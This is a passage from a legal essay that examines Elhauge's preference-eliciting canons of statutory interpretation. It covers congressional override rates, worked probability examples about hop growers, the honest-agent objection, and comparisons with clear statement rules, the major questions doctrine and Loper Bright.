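In the hop example, where the question matters for eight years, these two medians lead to opposite results. With a delay of two and a half years, refusing the relief is worth about 0.73 and granting it about 0.63. With a delay of 4.6 years, refusing is worth 0.60 and granting, the best guess, is worth 0.62. If the question will matter for thirty years, refusing is clearly better with either delay. An eliciting reading therefore suits a long-lived question better than a temporary one. But both medians cover only rulings that Congress eventually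 overrode, which are a minority of all rulings.

### Whether a low override rate hides a high one

Using Eskridge's 1991 data, Elhauge calculates that Congress overrides 6 to 8 per cent of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions. Although this rate looks far too low for a theory that depends on corrections, he argues that it mixes different kinds of case. He thinks the Court usually estimates legislative preferences accurately, which leaves Congress nothing to correct. If the Court uses eliciting rules in only ten of every hundred decisions, nearly all of the six to eight overrides could come from those ten.

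Garrett's review reports the resulting override rate as 60 to 90 per cent in one passage and 80 to 90 per cent in another. Simple division gives 60 to 80 per cent. A higher figure requires a further assumption, for instance that a few of the ten eliciting readings matched what Congress wanted and so needed no correction.

She mainly objects that Elhauge assumes a share of one tenth, which she suspects is too low. If the true share were 30 per cent, the same overrides would imply a rate of at most 20 to 27 per cent.

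The inference also assumes that Congress overrides eliciting rulings and hardly any others. If the two-thirds of overrides that update policy would have happened anyway, that leaves between two and three overrides per hundred decisions. Even if eliciting rulings make up only a tenth of all decisions, Congress would then override roughly a quarter of them.

Elhauge's own conditions also limit how often Congress can be expected to override eliciting readings. If only two readings are plausible, Congress will override the eliciting one only when the judge's best guess about what Congress wanted was right. The override rate therefore cannot be higher than her confidence in that guess. If she is 60 per cent confident, at most 60 per cent of her eliciting rulings would be overridden, even if Congress corrected every mistake. A rate of 80 per cent would mean that judges ruled against guesses that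 were at least 80 per cent likely to be right, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that Congress's preferences be unclear. This difficulty is smaller when there are several plausible readings, because the eliciting one can then be unlikely even if no other reading is clearly the most likely.

The figure of 6 to 8 per cent is out of date. Christiansen and Eskridge's fuller search found 143 overrides in the 1970s and 1980s, so the rate in those years was probably somewhat higher than Elhauge thought. The rate was probably lower in the 2000s, when Congress passed about a quarter as many overrides as in the 1990s. The Court was also deciding fewer cases, so the rate fell by less than the number of overrides did.

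### What happens when the odds are low

Nobody has measured the rate for eliciting rulings separately, so it is worth seeing what follows if it is closer to the overall rate than to Elhauge's figure. Suppose that a judge is 60 per cent sure that the legislature wants the hop growers to have the relief. If she wrongly grants it, the chance of a correction is 2 per cent. If she wrongly refuses it, the chance is 10 per cent. Leaving delay aside, the chances of a good ending are:

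- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.61 if she grants the relief;
- 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46 if she refuses it.

The judge does clearly better by following her best guess, even though the legislature is five times as likely to correct a wrong refusal as a wrong grant, because nine in ten wrong refusals would still last. With these odds, the eliciting reading is better only if she is less than about 52 per cent sure of her best guess, which is barely better than even odds. If she were 60 per cent sure, the chance of correcting a wrong refusal would have to rise to about 35 per cent for the eliciting reading to be worth choosing.

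Lenity may be in this position, since Solan observed that Congress rarely overrides rulings that apply it. If so, lenity needs another justification in most cases where courts use it.

Elhauge can reply that these are averages. He recommends eliciting rules only for cases where the odds of correction are unusually good, and *Hamdan* shows that such cases exist. The low average does not undermine his proposal if judges can identify those cases beforehand.

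The evidence weakens his other defence of the low rate, that canons make legislators draft more clearly in advance. According to an essay published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman found that the congressional staff who write bills did not know some of the canons and did not draft with the others in mind. Staff may still learn from a well-publicised defeat in court, but if they mostly ignore the canons, the canons will make few statutes clearer.

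### Why silence does not show approval

Elhauge takes legislative silence after most rulings as a sign that the Court has usually judged the legislature's preferences correctly. Garrett suggests that Congress may instead disagree, but not strongly enough to overcome the obstacles to passing a bill. Elhauge's own first step also weakens his inference, because there he tells judges that legislative inaction normally proves little about current preferences. It can't prove much more about the courts' record as a whole.

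The Supreme Court made the same inference in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Congress had not amended Title VII, the federal statute on discrimination at work, after an earlier ruling that allowed some affirmative action, and the Court took this as support for that ruling. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that Congress might do nothing because it approved of the law as it stood, but also because it could not agree on a change, did not know about the ruling, did not care, or was afraid to vote.

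He also pointed out that a statute is usually a bargain. Suppose some legislators accepted a limit on the hop relief only because others insisted on it. If a court then interprets the statute as having no such limit, the legislators who never wanted it have no reason to vote to restore it. The legislature that made the bargain would have restored the limit, but several elections may have passed by the time a court rules, and according to the Federalist Society essay, the remaining members may not want to use political capital to correct the mistake.

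How much a judge can learn from the legislature's silence depends on how often the legislature corrects rulings it dislikes. With the high odds of correction used earlier in the hop example, silence after a refusal raised the chance that the refusal was right from 40 to 77 per cent. With the low odds, the judge learns almost nothing from silence, which raises the chance that a refusal was right only from 40 to about 43 per cent (40 cases in 94) and the chance that a grant was right only from 60 to 60.5 per cent.

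Courts are then reluctant to overturn a mistaken reading that the legislature has not corrected. The Supreme Court gives its precedents "special force" when they interpret a statute, because Congress can always change the statute. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015) it said that critics of such a ruling could "take their objections across the street" to Congress. If the legislature doesn't respond to an eliciting reading, that reading therefore becomes settled law, even though the court that chose it thought the legislature slightly more likely to have wanted another. A court using such readings would need to be more willing than usual to abandon them after some years of legislative silence.

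### Whether judges can forecast a correction

The discussion so far suggests that eliciting rules are worthwhile only in some cases, and Garrett doubts that judges can identify those cases. Elhauge asks whether there is "persistent one-sided political demand for legislation". To answer, a judge must compare the strength of the interest groups on each side and estimate how long an override would take. Courts have no particular skill at either task. Garrett thinks that even if the work fell mainly to the Supreme Court, the justices would struggle to make the calculations and to agree on the answer. She foresees a new industry of political scientists giving expert evidence about the odds of correction.

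The research on overrides gives judges some help. Christiansen and Eskridge found that several features of a decision were associated with a later override:

- the justices were closely divided;
- the Court rejected a federal agency's interpretation;
- it narrowed the reach of federal regulation, except in tax and intellectual property cases;
- it relied on the plain meaning of the text, especially against strong legislative history;
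- one or more justices invited Congress to act.

A judge can see most of these without an expert witness. However, Christiansen and Eskridge offer them only as correlations, and don't say that adopting a plain-meaning argument would cause Congress to respond. The list gives no probabilities, so a judge who needs a 35 per cent chance of correction can't tell from it whether she has one. The background rate has also changed a great deal. A judge who relied on the record of the 1990s would have badly overestimated the chance of correction ten years later, as did specialists who had the whole record.

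*The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* examines overrides from 1946 to 1990. It finds that Congress was more likely to override a decision the further that decision lay ideologically from the views of pivotal legislators, meaning those whose support a bill needs to pass. This supports Elhauge's assumption that overrides reflect what legislators want. The finding is less helpful to a judge trying to predict an override, because she would need to know how far each reading lay from the pivotal legislators' views. If she knew that, she would already have a fair idea of which reading they preferred, and on Elhauge's theory she should adopt it.

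Elhauge again answers that the existing canons already reflect these estimates, so judges don't have to make them. Garrett accepts that some canons work as rules of thumb, but she expects them to be wrong in some cases and judges to adjust them to the facts.

The low-odds calculation raises a different problem with this answer. Judges who apply a canon in every case get only the average chance of correction, which may be too low to justify the canon. If they instead apply it only where correction is likely, they have to forecast again. The answer works only for canons that track very large and lasting differences in political strength. Lenity is the most plausible candidate, but even for lenity the evidence on overrides is mixed.

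In *Judging under Uncertainty* (2006), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule criticised what he called "democracy-forcing" interpretation, by which courts try to make legislatures write clearer laws. His objection would apply even if every judge were a good forecaster. Judges disagree about how to read statutes, and probably only some of them would adopt such a method. The legislature would then receive no consistent signal.

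If only some judges adopt the approach, the result could be worse than if none did. The drafters of the tax relief might go through the crops one by one only if they thought a court was more likely than not to treat the list as complete. If only a third of judges would treat it that way, the drafters would not check each crop, and the statute would be no clearer. Hop growers who came before those judges would still lose their relief.

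Elhauge denies that his approach needs coordination among judges and stresses that the Supreme Court has the main role in applying eliciting rules. This is a good reply for overrides, because a single Supreme Court ruling binds every other federal court and can send the losing side to Congress, whatever other judges think about interpretation. It is weaker for advance drafting, because drafters need to predict how courts will treat a question that may never reach the Supreme Court. If the theory relies on the Supreme Court alone, it also offers little to lower-court judges, who decide most statutory cases.

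Elhauge points out that a ruling affects the legislature whatever the judge intends, so ignoring the consequences doesn't make her choice neutral. But if her forecasts of how the legislature will respond are little better than chance, she will do better to follow her best guess about what it wants, which is at least based on the text and the legislative history.

### When courts read the correction narrowly

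Courts have to interpret an override after it passes, and the legal scholar Deborah Widiss has shown that they sometimes read it so narrowly that the old ruling survives. The calculations so far leave this out. According to Christiansen and Eskridge, she calls the surviving rulings "shadow precedents" because the Supreme Court still applies them to some extent after Congress has overridden them. She named a related difficulty the "hydra problem", after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

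The problem arises because the same words often appear in several statutes. Suppose the legislature answers the judge's refusal by adding "hop fields" to the list in the tax statute. A separate statute on farm loans has the same list of orchards, vineyards and vegetable farms, but nobody thinks to amend it. When a hop grower applies for a loan, the court may treat the original refusal as still binding on the meaning of the list. It may even hold that because the legislature added hops to one statute, it must have meant to leave them out of the other, which would leave the grower worse off under the loan statute than if the legislature had never replied.

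The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). In 1991 Congress had amended Title VII to let workers win by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor in an employer's decision. The Court refused to apply that standard to the age discrimination statute, partly because Congress had not added the same words to it.

Christiansen and Eskridge warn Congress about the same danger. They think it may be too much to ask staff to search the whole federal code for every provision an override might affect. They suggest that Congress instead pass a general rule instructing courts not to draw such inferences on a particular issue. They also report that overrides frequently made the law more predictable, so courts do not usually read corrections narrowly.

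Even an occasional failure makes provoking an override less valuable, though. In the hop example with a two-year delay, refusing the relief was worth 0.76 and granting it 0.63. If courts read one override in four so narrowly that it achieves nothing, those figures fall to 0.67 and 0.62, and the eliciting reading loses more than half of its advantage. The canon that treats a list as complete can do harm twice, since a court may use it first to refuse the growers relief and then to narrow the amendment they obtain.

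## Who pays for the correction, and whether an honest agent may provoke it

A correction usually comes too late for the person who lost the case. Maurice Rivers and Robert Davison, two garage mechanics, sued the haulage company Roadway Express, saying it had fired them in 1986 because of their race. Before the trial, the Supreme Court narrowed the civil rights statute they relied on, and the trial judge dismissed their claim under it. Congress overrode the Court's ruling in 1991. In *Rivers v. Roadway Express* (1994), the Court held that the override did not cover firings before it passed, so the reading Congress had rejected still governed the mechanics' case.

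Courts presume that a new statute applies only to the future unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and legislators may not be able to agree to do so. Garrett cites the 1991 Act's provision on its starting date as an example of deliberate ambiguity.

Even a backdated override may not help the litigant. Lilly Ledbetter lost her unequal pay claim in the Supreme Court on 29 May 2007. The Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act became law in 2009 and took effect as if Congress had passed it the day before the ruling, but she received nothing because her case was over. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Court had held that Congress may not order courts to reopen final judgments. So a private party who has won a final judgment can keep it, even when a later override undoes the rights that the ruling created.

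The legislature could refund the hop grower's tax because a government can give up what it has won. If he had lost to a neighbour instead, the legislature could only have compensated him with public money.

The gain from an eliciting reading falls unevenly, as the hop case shows. The judge is 60 per cent sure that the legislature wants the relief, and the legislature would correct 80 per cent of wrong refusals. Imagine 100 such cases, each about a different crop, with amendments that apply only to the future. If the judges follow their best guess and grant relief, 60 of the 100 litigants get the result the legislature wanted. If they choose the eliciting reading and refuse it, only 40 do. The legislature later amends the statute in favour of another 48, but the amendments don't apply to their cases. The eliciting reading does better overall only because of its effect on everyone else the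 statute covers.

Elhauge could answer that an unclear statute gave the grower no firm right to the relief. But the grower had the slightly better argument, and he lost because other growers were well placed to complain. Elhauge also rejects settling unclear statutes in favour of whoever has relied on them, because he thinks this would make the law match enactable preferences less well and encourage people to rely too much on doubtful readings. That is a fair answer to a grower who planted a field because he hoped the tax code would be read in his favour, but it doesn't help one who would have planted it anyway and only wants his case decided on its merits.

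The loss is easiest to defend when it is money, the opposing party is the government, and the loser will benefit from the amendment for years afterwards. A growers' association that pays for a test case comes close to this, since the members who gain from the amendment share the cost of losing. The loss is much harder to defend when it falls on a single person who will never face the question again. The 1991 Act protected later workers, but it did not restore Rivers and Davison's old claim.

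Under the rule of lenity, the state loses the case. Because it prosecutes regularly, it can use the amended statute against later offenders, and to that extent lenity puts the loss on a suitable party. But the new statute cannot be applied to the freed defendant, as in *Keeler*, and the victim gets nothing from later prosecutions. A narrow reading can also undo old convictions. After *McNally*, a federal judge threw out the mail fraud conviction of Marvin Mandel, a former governor of Maryland, and the 1988 override could not restore it.

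### When the legislature goes further than it needed to

The legal scholar William Stuntz explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why legislatures tend to widen criminal law and seldom narrow it. Voters want criminals punished, and legislators gain by voting for new crimes. Prosecutors want convictions with little effort, and broad, overlapping crimes let them bring more charges and press harder for a guilty plea. Legislators also risk little by defining a crime too broadly, because they can expect prosecutors to leave sympathetic people alone. So when a court reads a crime narrowly, the legislature is likely to respond by broadening it.

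If Stuntz is right, lenity can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. A narrow reading frees a few defendants, but the legislature then creates a new crime that exposes many more people to prosecution for decades.

The mail fraud statute partly bears him out. Congress answered *McNally* with a single 28-word sentence that did not define the "honest services" it protected. After 22 years of prosecutions, the Supreme Court had to limit the provision to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), because a wider reading would have made it unconstitutionally vague. But Congress does not always answer a narrow reading with a broader crime. A bill to widen this one again, introduced later in 2010, did not pass. California's response to *Keeler*, with its exceptions, was also fairly careful.

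A legislature cannot overshoot under Elhauge's definition, because whatever it enacts was enactable. But Stuntz's account suggests that a statute can still overstate what legislators wanted punished, if they vote for a broad crime while expecting prosecutors to use only part of it. The text then shows only what they were willing to vote for. A judge who provoked the statute to learn what they wanted would be misled.

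### Whether moderates will still compromise

A provocative reading may also affect whether legislators make bargains. Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast argued in *The Paradox of Expansionist Statutory Interpretations* (2007) that courts read the landmark civil rights and environmental statutes of the 1960s and 1970s broadly and so undid the compromises behind them. On their account, moderates came to expect courts to stretch any limited bill they supported, so they voted to keep the law as it was. People who persuade courts to read progressive statutes broadly therefore make it harder to pass new ones.

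Droske sets out their model and takes from it the seven-member legislature he uses against Elhauge. Each member votes for whichever is closer to her own position, the bill or the existing law, and a bill needs five votes. For example, the members might be at points 1 to 7, the bill at 4 and the existing law at 6.5. Member 5 is 1 unit from the bill and 1.5 from the existing law, so she votes for the bill and it passes. But if she expects a court to move the new statute to 3, it would end up 2 units from her, farther than the existing law. She then votes no, and the bill fails with four votes.

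In the same example, if the court unexpectedly moves the statute to 3 after it has passed, members 4 to 7 would all rather return it to 4. They are a majority of the legislature, but they are one vote short of passing the correction.

To draw a response, the court has to go further. If it reads the statute at 2, member 3 will join the other four in supporting any bill just short of 4, so they can almost restore the bargain. If it reads the statute at 1, she will accept anything just short of 5, and whoever drafts the bill can move the law past the original bargain. A more extreme reading therefore widens the range of bills that could pass. This is a problem for Elhauge, because the provocation is supposed to reveal an enactable preference, and here it helps determine what is enactable.

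Rodriguez and Weingast did not discuss Elhauge. In an essay that grew out of Elhauge's 2006 talk at Northwestern University, Droske asks whether their warning also applies to Elhauge. Droske gives the current-preferences rule some credit. It lets a court change its reading of a statute only when the legislature's own position has changed, and the court may not favour one party when the legislature is deadlocked. A moderate has less to fear from that than from a judge who updates statutes to suit public opinion.

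Droske still expects moderates to hold back. Elhauge limits his rules to unclear statutes but has not defined when a statute is unclear, so a judge who dislikes a bargain can call its wording ambiguous. Droske cites a 1998 study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, which found that judges had used the *Chevron* doctrine selectively, in ways that suited their politics. Like Garrett, he objects to relying on agencies for evidence of what Congress wants, and he adds that agencies do not need to win the fifth vote that gives a moderate her power. As a remedy, he suggests that courts consult current preferences only when they cannot readily find out what the enactors wanted.

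His essay covers only the estimating rules. The eliciting rules already come close to the limit he proposes, because a judge uses them only after failing to get a usable estimate of what the enactors wanted. But they also require her to choose a reading that she thinks is probably further from the bargain. A moderate could accept that risk if she trusted the legislature to restore the bargain afterwards. Droske doubts that she should trust it. He argues that if broad readings have polarised Congress beyond compromise, Elhauge cannot assume that it will overturn rulings it dislikes on subjects as divisive as civil rights. On this view, each reading meant to provoke a correction makes the next correction less likely.

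The history behind the model is open to question. Droske says the model is meant to explain why Congress has passed no significant progressive legislation since the 1970s. But Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act and a large revision of the Clean Air Act in 1990. It also overrode more Supreme Court decisions in the 1990s than in any other decade Christiansen and Eskridge counted. The model is more convincing as an account of what a moderate would do if she could predict how courts would read a bill than as a history of why Congress changed.

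### What the legislature leaves undone

A correction can delay laws that people outside the case are waiting for, because the legislature spends its time on hops instead. As Garrett noted, Elhauge uses this delay as an argument for the estimating rules. The delayed work may include revising clear statutes that have become undesirable, which no court can do. For example, a judge cannot change a tax rate that a statute states plainly, though she can settle an unclear list of crops.

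This seems to count against every eliciting reading, since each one gives the legislature work that a court could have done. Elhauge can reply that he keeps these readings for cases where the court has no good evidence of what the legislature wants, so the legislature spends its time supplying that evidence. His position is consistent, but it sets a higher standard than his three conditions state, since none of them requires the question to be worth the legislature's time.

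### Whether the agent is honest

Suppose a host leaves his steward a standing order for wine with dinner but forgets to say which colour. The steward cannot reach him. He thinks the host slightly prefers red, but he knows the host would send back an unwanted white at once and would politely drink an unwanted red for years. So the steward buys white. The host may well end up with the wine he wants, but he could still feel that the steward had not done as asked.

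The same complaint applies to the judge. She is supposed to carry out the legislature's wishes, but she has knowingly chosen the reading she thinks it is less likely to want. Elhauge accepts that canons of this kind seem inconsistent with honest-agent theories, including his own. He answers that the agent serves the final result. A reading that goes against the legislature's probable wishes can still serve the legislature if its response removes the doubt about those wishes and the law ends up closer to them.

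In his article on estimating preferences, Elhauge writes that an honest interpretive agent tries to make interpretations satisfy the preferences of whoever made the text. An eliciting reading fails that test when the judge adopts it, and passes only if the test covers the law that eventually results, including any amendment. It is reasonable to measure an agent by results, but Elhauge does not let a judge misread a clear statute to make the legislature improve it. Even on his view, then, the agent has duties about how she reaches the result, presumably including a duty to tell the truth about what she is doing.

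A judge who hides her reason for refusing the relief misleads the legislature she is supposed to serve. She writes that the best reading of "orchards, vineyards and vegetable farms" leaves out hops, though she privately thinks it slightly more likely that the legislature wanted to include them. Legislators who read her opinion will think the court found their wording fairly clear, when they most need to know that it did not. Other courts may apply her reasoning to the same list in other statutes. Nobody can check whether the growers really were better placed to get an amendment, because her opinion never mentions that reason.

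Elhauge's argument about appointments strengthens the case against concealment. He says that a political system would not want to appoint judges who use unclear statutes to advance their own views, and would try to screen them out and reverse their rulings. Unless a judge who is trying to provoke the legislature gives her reason, nobody can tell her from a judge who simply dislikes tax relief, because both rule against what the legislature probably wanted and both say that the text required it.

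Now suppose she does give it. She writes that the statute doesn't settle the question, that she leans slightly towards the growers, and that she is ruling against them because they can easily take the matter to the legislature, whereas nobody would do so if she wrongly ruled for them. The legislature now knows the question is open. A later court has grounds to reconsider the ruling if the legislature doesn't respond, and the tax office can dispute her account of who has influence. She has a good claim to be an honest agent, and so does the steward if he leaves a note with the bottle.

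By Garrett's account, Elhauge recommends in his conclusion that judges be more transparent about the current-preferences rules and other parts of his framework. In his opening chapter, Elhauge says that judges can be honest agents without always claiming to have found a clear meaning, and he hopes that better default rules will reduce strained claims of that kind. His defence of the eliciting rules depends on this recommendation more than he suggests, because the honest-agent argument is convincing only when the judge gives her reason.

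Elhauge reports that a tenth of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions expressly invite Congress to override them. In these invitations, the Court tells Congress that it would welcome a response, but not that it chose its reading to get one. Even a judge who is quite sure what a statute means may invite an override because she thinks the statute unwise.

Johnson (2024) found that in criminal cases the Court instead usually based its narrow readings on the ordinary meaning of the particular statute, an approach he calls "ad hoc". He argues that this encourages legislatures to keep enacting broad criminal statutes, and prosecutors and courts to keep applying them broadly. If he is right, the problem Stuntz describes may come partly from the reasons courts give, because legislators can't learn how to write the next statute from a ruling based on the wording of one.

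Openness also creates problems. The grower would read that the judge thought he had the slightly better case but ruled against him because his trade has an effective association. Many people would find that an odd reason for losing a lawsuit. Lawyers would soon adapt, with the growers' counsel arguing that the association is weak and the tax office arguing that it has little influence in the legislature itself. The judge would then be hearing evidence about lobbying in a dispute about crops. Elhauge hopes to spare judges this by having them follow existing canons, but a judge who cites only the canon is again leaving out the reason for the ruling.

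### Whether the political process deserves the deference

Some critics object to the agent's loyalty itself, because they think that organised interests have too much influence over legislation and that judges should use unclear statutes to correct for it. Elhauge replies that such critics would have no reason to obey clear statutes either, and that evidence of interest-group influence over legislatures does not show that courts are freer from it. He thinks that if the process is as bad as the critics say, they have a case for political or constitutional reform but still lack a theory of how to read statutes. He gives a similar answer to scholars who distrust legislative majorities because the outcome of a vote can depend on the order in which the options come up.

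A judge applying Elhauge's eliciting rule and one of these critics might refuse the hop growers relief in the same words. The critic wants the refusal to last because it takes something from a group that usually gets its way, whereas the judge wants the legislature to overturn it if the growers should have had the relief. Elhauge therefore rejects a general rule of reading unclear statutes against interest groups, since it would apply even where the legislature was unlikely to correct the result.

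His reply works well against a critic who trusts the legislature when a statute is clear but distrusts it when the statute is unclear. It is a weaker defence of the eliciting rules, which need some groups to have better access to the legislature than others. A judge who follows an estimating rule can stay neutral about whether that access is fair, but one who provokes the growers is relying on it. Her ruling may prompt them to use that access to win relief that most legislators would have refused in a separate vote.

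## Other ways of making a legislature speak

Elhauge's eliciting rules are easy to confuse with other methods of getting a legislature to say what it wants. The methods differ in purpose and in when a court uses them.

| Method | When a court uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting rule | The legislature's wishes are unclear, and it would correct one mistake much more often than the other | Bringing the law closer to enactable preferences |
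| Clear statement rule | A statute touches a protected subject, such as the powers of the states | Protecting that subject unless the legislature plainly decides otherwise |
| Major questions doctrine | The executive claims a power of great economic or political importance | Keeping such decisions with Congress |
| Minimal-effect rule | Any statute is unclear | Leaving things as they were |
| Disclosure canon | A provision may hide a benefit for a special interest | Making legislators reveal such deals before they vote |
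| Striking down | Legislators left a gap to avoid responsibility | Making them take the decision themselves |
| Open request | A judge thinks a statute needs attention | Telling the legislature about the problem |

### Rules that demand clear words

Under a clear statement rule, a court will not read a statute as having a certain kind of effect unless the text plainly says so. Such a rule is stronger than a canon that only breaks ties between about equally good readings, because a court may use it to pass over the most natural reading. American courts apply such rules when a statute might reach conduct abroad, breach international law or intrude on the powers of the states. Hessick and Kennedy (2019), in *Criminal Clear Statement Rules*, want judges to develop new ones for criminal law, because legislators gain by looking tough on crime and have little reason to draft carefully.

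Congress sometimes responds to these rules with legislation. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that Title VII did not protect Americans working abroad for American companies, and Congress extended the statute to them the same year. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court confined a securities fraud statute to transactions within the United States. Within a month Congress passed a provision on foreign transactions with strong American links, but it applies only to suits by the government.

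A court applying a clear statement rule doesn't need Congress to respond, though. If Congress had ignored both rulings, the Court would still have kept American law from intruding on other countries' affairs, which is the rule's purpose. An eliciting ruling has usually failed if the legislature doesn't respond, so only a judge trying to elicit a response has to ask who would seek a correction.

Lenity can serve either purpose. Johnson traces the American version to an 1820 opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the legislature, not the Court, defines crimes. Dan Kahan reads this as a duty as well as a right, so Congress must define crimes even when doing so is inconvenient. On Marshall's view, the legislature owes the public a clear decision, whereas Elhauge treats lenity as one way for judges to meet their duty to give the legislature a good result.

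### The major questions doctrine and the tariff case

The major questions doctrine is in effect a clear statement rule for the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Courts are most suspicious when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute. For example, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the executive from cancelling student loans under a power to "waive or modify" loan requirements.

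On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court left a much larger question to Congress when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. The 1977 Act lets a President "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. President Donald Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most imports, which no earlier President had done. The government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

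Much as in *Hamdan*, Congress was more likely to correct a ruling against the President than one in his favor, as Elhauge requires. If the Court had upheld the tariffs, opponents in Congress would have needed two-thirds of each house to overcome a veto. After the ruling, a President who wants the power needs only an ordinary statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised this point at the hearing, when he called the transfer of power from Congress to the President a one-way ratchet.

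But the justices did not treat Congress's wishes as unclear. Only Chief Justice Roberts, Justice Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for herself and two others, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. In her view, "regulate" does not normally include taxing, and when Congress hands over power to set tariffs, it says so and sets limits. The three dissenters thought the Act clearly allowed tariffs. Judges who find a statute clear, in either direction, have no reason to apply an eliciting rule.

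Gorsuch's separate opinion, quoted in Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law*, states that the doctrine's purpose is to protect Congress's lawmaking power against the executive. A ruling can do that even if Congress never legislates on tariffs again. The losing side may not even ask Congress for a new law, because other statutes expressly let the executive impose tariffs in particular circumstances, and a President can use them to pursue some of the same policy. A judge who hoped to provoke legislation would therefore have to treat it as less likely. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine itself looked "more tenuous" after the case.

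### Reading every statute to do as little as possible

A broader proposal would have courts read every unclear statute in the way that either has the least effect or changes existing law the least. Elhauge sees both versions as attempts to elicit legislative preferences. He rejects them because they "are not limited to the conditions" in which eliciting is likely to satisfy those preferences better. He adds that they favour the status quo without good reason and that the Constitution does not require them.

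The hop case shows how much those conditions matter. There, refusing the relief ended well with probability 0.88 and granting it with 0.64. Now suppose that herb growers, who have no association, bring a similar claim. The judge is again 60 per cent sure that the legislature wants the relief, but it would correct only 5 per cent of mistakes in either direction. Refusing then ends well with probability 0.43 and granting with 0.62. If a quarter of unclear statutes resemble the hop case and the rest resemble the herb case, the average results, leaving delay aside, are:

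- 0.54 if the court always refuses, as a minimal-effect rule requires;
- 0.63 if it always follows its best guess;
- 0.69 if it refuses only in cases like the hop case.

With these invented proportions, a court that always minimises the statute's effect does worse than one that never tries to elicit anything.

A minimal-effect rule can also put the burden of seeking a correction on the side less able to get one. If a statute limits what factories may discharge into a river, the reading with the least effect favours the factories. The people downstream, who are many and scattered, must then ask for an amendment, and if they fail, the mistake lasts. The major questions doctrine carries the same risk when an agency tries to regulate a well-organised industry, as it did with cigarettes. A court can't tell from a question's importance which side could more easily get Congress to act. Importance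 may even make a correction less likely, because the parties are more likely to deadlock over a question that matters a great deal to both.

### Loper Bright as a penalty on Congress

Some writers describe *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of statutes, as a penalty default for Congress. In Notice & Comment's *The Penalty Default After Loper Bright*, the economist John Meisel argues that under *Chevron*, Congress lost little by enacting vague wording and leaving the difficult questions to agencies. Now that courts settle those questions, Congress loses more by being vague and has a stronger reason to be precise.

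Meisel is unsure whether the penalty will work. He expects Congress to write more precisely on prominent subjects, while polarisation, thin majorities and the filibuster keep it from doing so elsewhere. He also points out that a word such as "feasible" is often an instruction to experts rather than a careless gap. Congress may use it because nobody can know what future conditions will require.

Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer at an advocacy group, defends the penalty in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule* (2026). He thinks Congress should always have avoided ambiguity, and can do so without regulating every detail by saying expressly which decisions it is delegating. He accepts that Congress will need more subject experts, and drafters who can anticipate how judges will read a bill. His evidence so far concerns the executive more than Congress. A presidential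 order now requires regulations to follow the best reading of the statute, and officials who draft regulations think it increasingly important to identify specific delegations.

The comparison with a penalty default is loose. The miller in *Hadley* knows which term he will get if he stays silent and dislikes it, whereas Congress can't be sure which reading a court will choose and may like the result. Congress does lose the ability to leave the choice to an agency, but it loses this for every unclear statute that an agency administers, whether or not it is likely to respond. *Loper Bright* also requires judges to adopt the best reading, while an eliciting rule sometimes requires a different one.

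Gluck (2024), in *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, argues that the Court has no coherent theory of its relationship with Congress. If she is right, legislators will struggle to learn how to avoid the penalty. The earlier evidence that the staff who write bills ignore many canons is another reason to doubt that they will respond much.

### Hidden deals and avoided decisions

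Kysar proposes a disclosure canon under which courts penalise hidden special-interest deals by assuming that members of Congress have followed their own rules. She finds the same method in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*. The Court refused to treat continued funding for the dam as a change to the Endangered Species Act, reasoning that members would otherwise have to study the background of every project before voting to fund it. It also cited a House rule against changing substantive law in spending bills. Members routinely ignore or waive such rules, so the Court was supporting a rule that Congress had made but had trouble enforcing. Elhauge treats the case as an example of a canon drawing a response from Congress. On Kysar's reading, the canon concerns how Congress may change the law, and the Court would have had the same reason to apply it if Congress had never responded.

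The dam's supporters later won their exemption in a spending bill, this time in words clear enough to satisfy a court. But Zygmunt Plater, the law professor who argued the case against the dam, has described how the House added the clause in less than a minute, without a reading. A canon can force legislators to put a deal into the text without ensuring that their colleagues read it.

Another possible penalty, according to Kysar, is the principle that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make large changes through vague or minor provisions. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), when it held that the Attorney General could not stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide. Elhauge explains the ruling as a refusal to defer to a reading that plainly conflicted with what the legislature wanted. The two explanations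 are compatible. Kysar accepts that the principle may usually just reflect what Congress intended, and that it penalises legislators only when they have hidden something. When Elhauge criticised interest-group theories of interpretation in 1991, he exempted theories that aim only to expose hidden deals.

In *The Penalty Default Canon*, Krawiec and Baker (2004) address a different problem, which is that legislators sometimes leave a provision incomplete so that a court or an agency will take the blame for a hard choice. They propose a harsher penalty, in which courts would strike down such a provision as an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power after examining the legislative history and the interest groups involved. One of their examples is a 1995 securities statute that requires investors who allege fraud to state facts supporting a "strong inference" about the defendant's state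 of mind, but does not specify how strong the inference must be.

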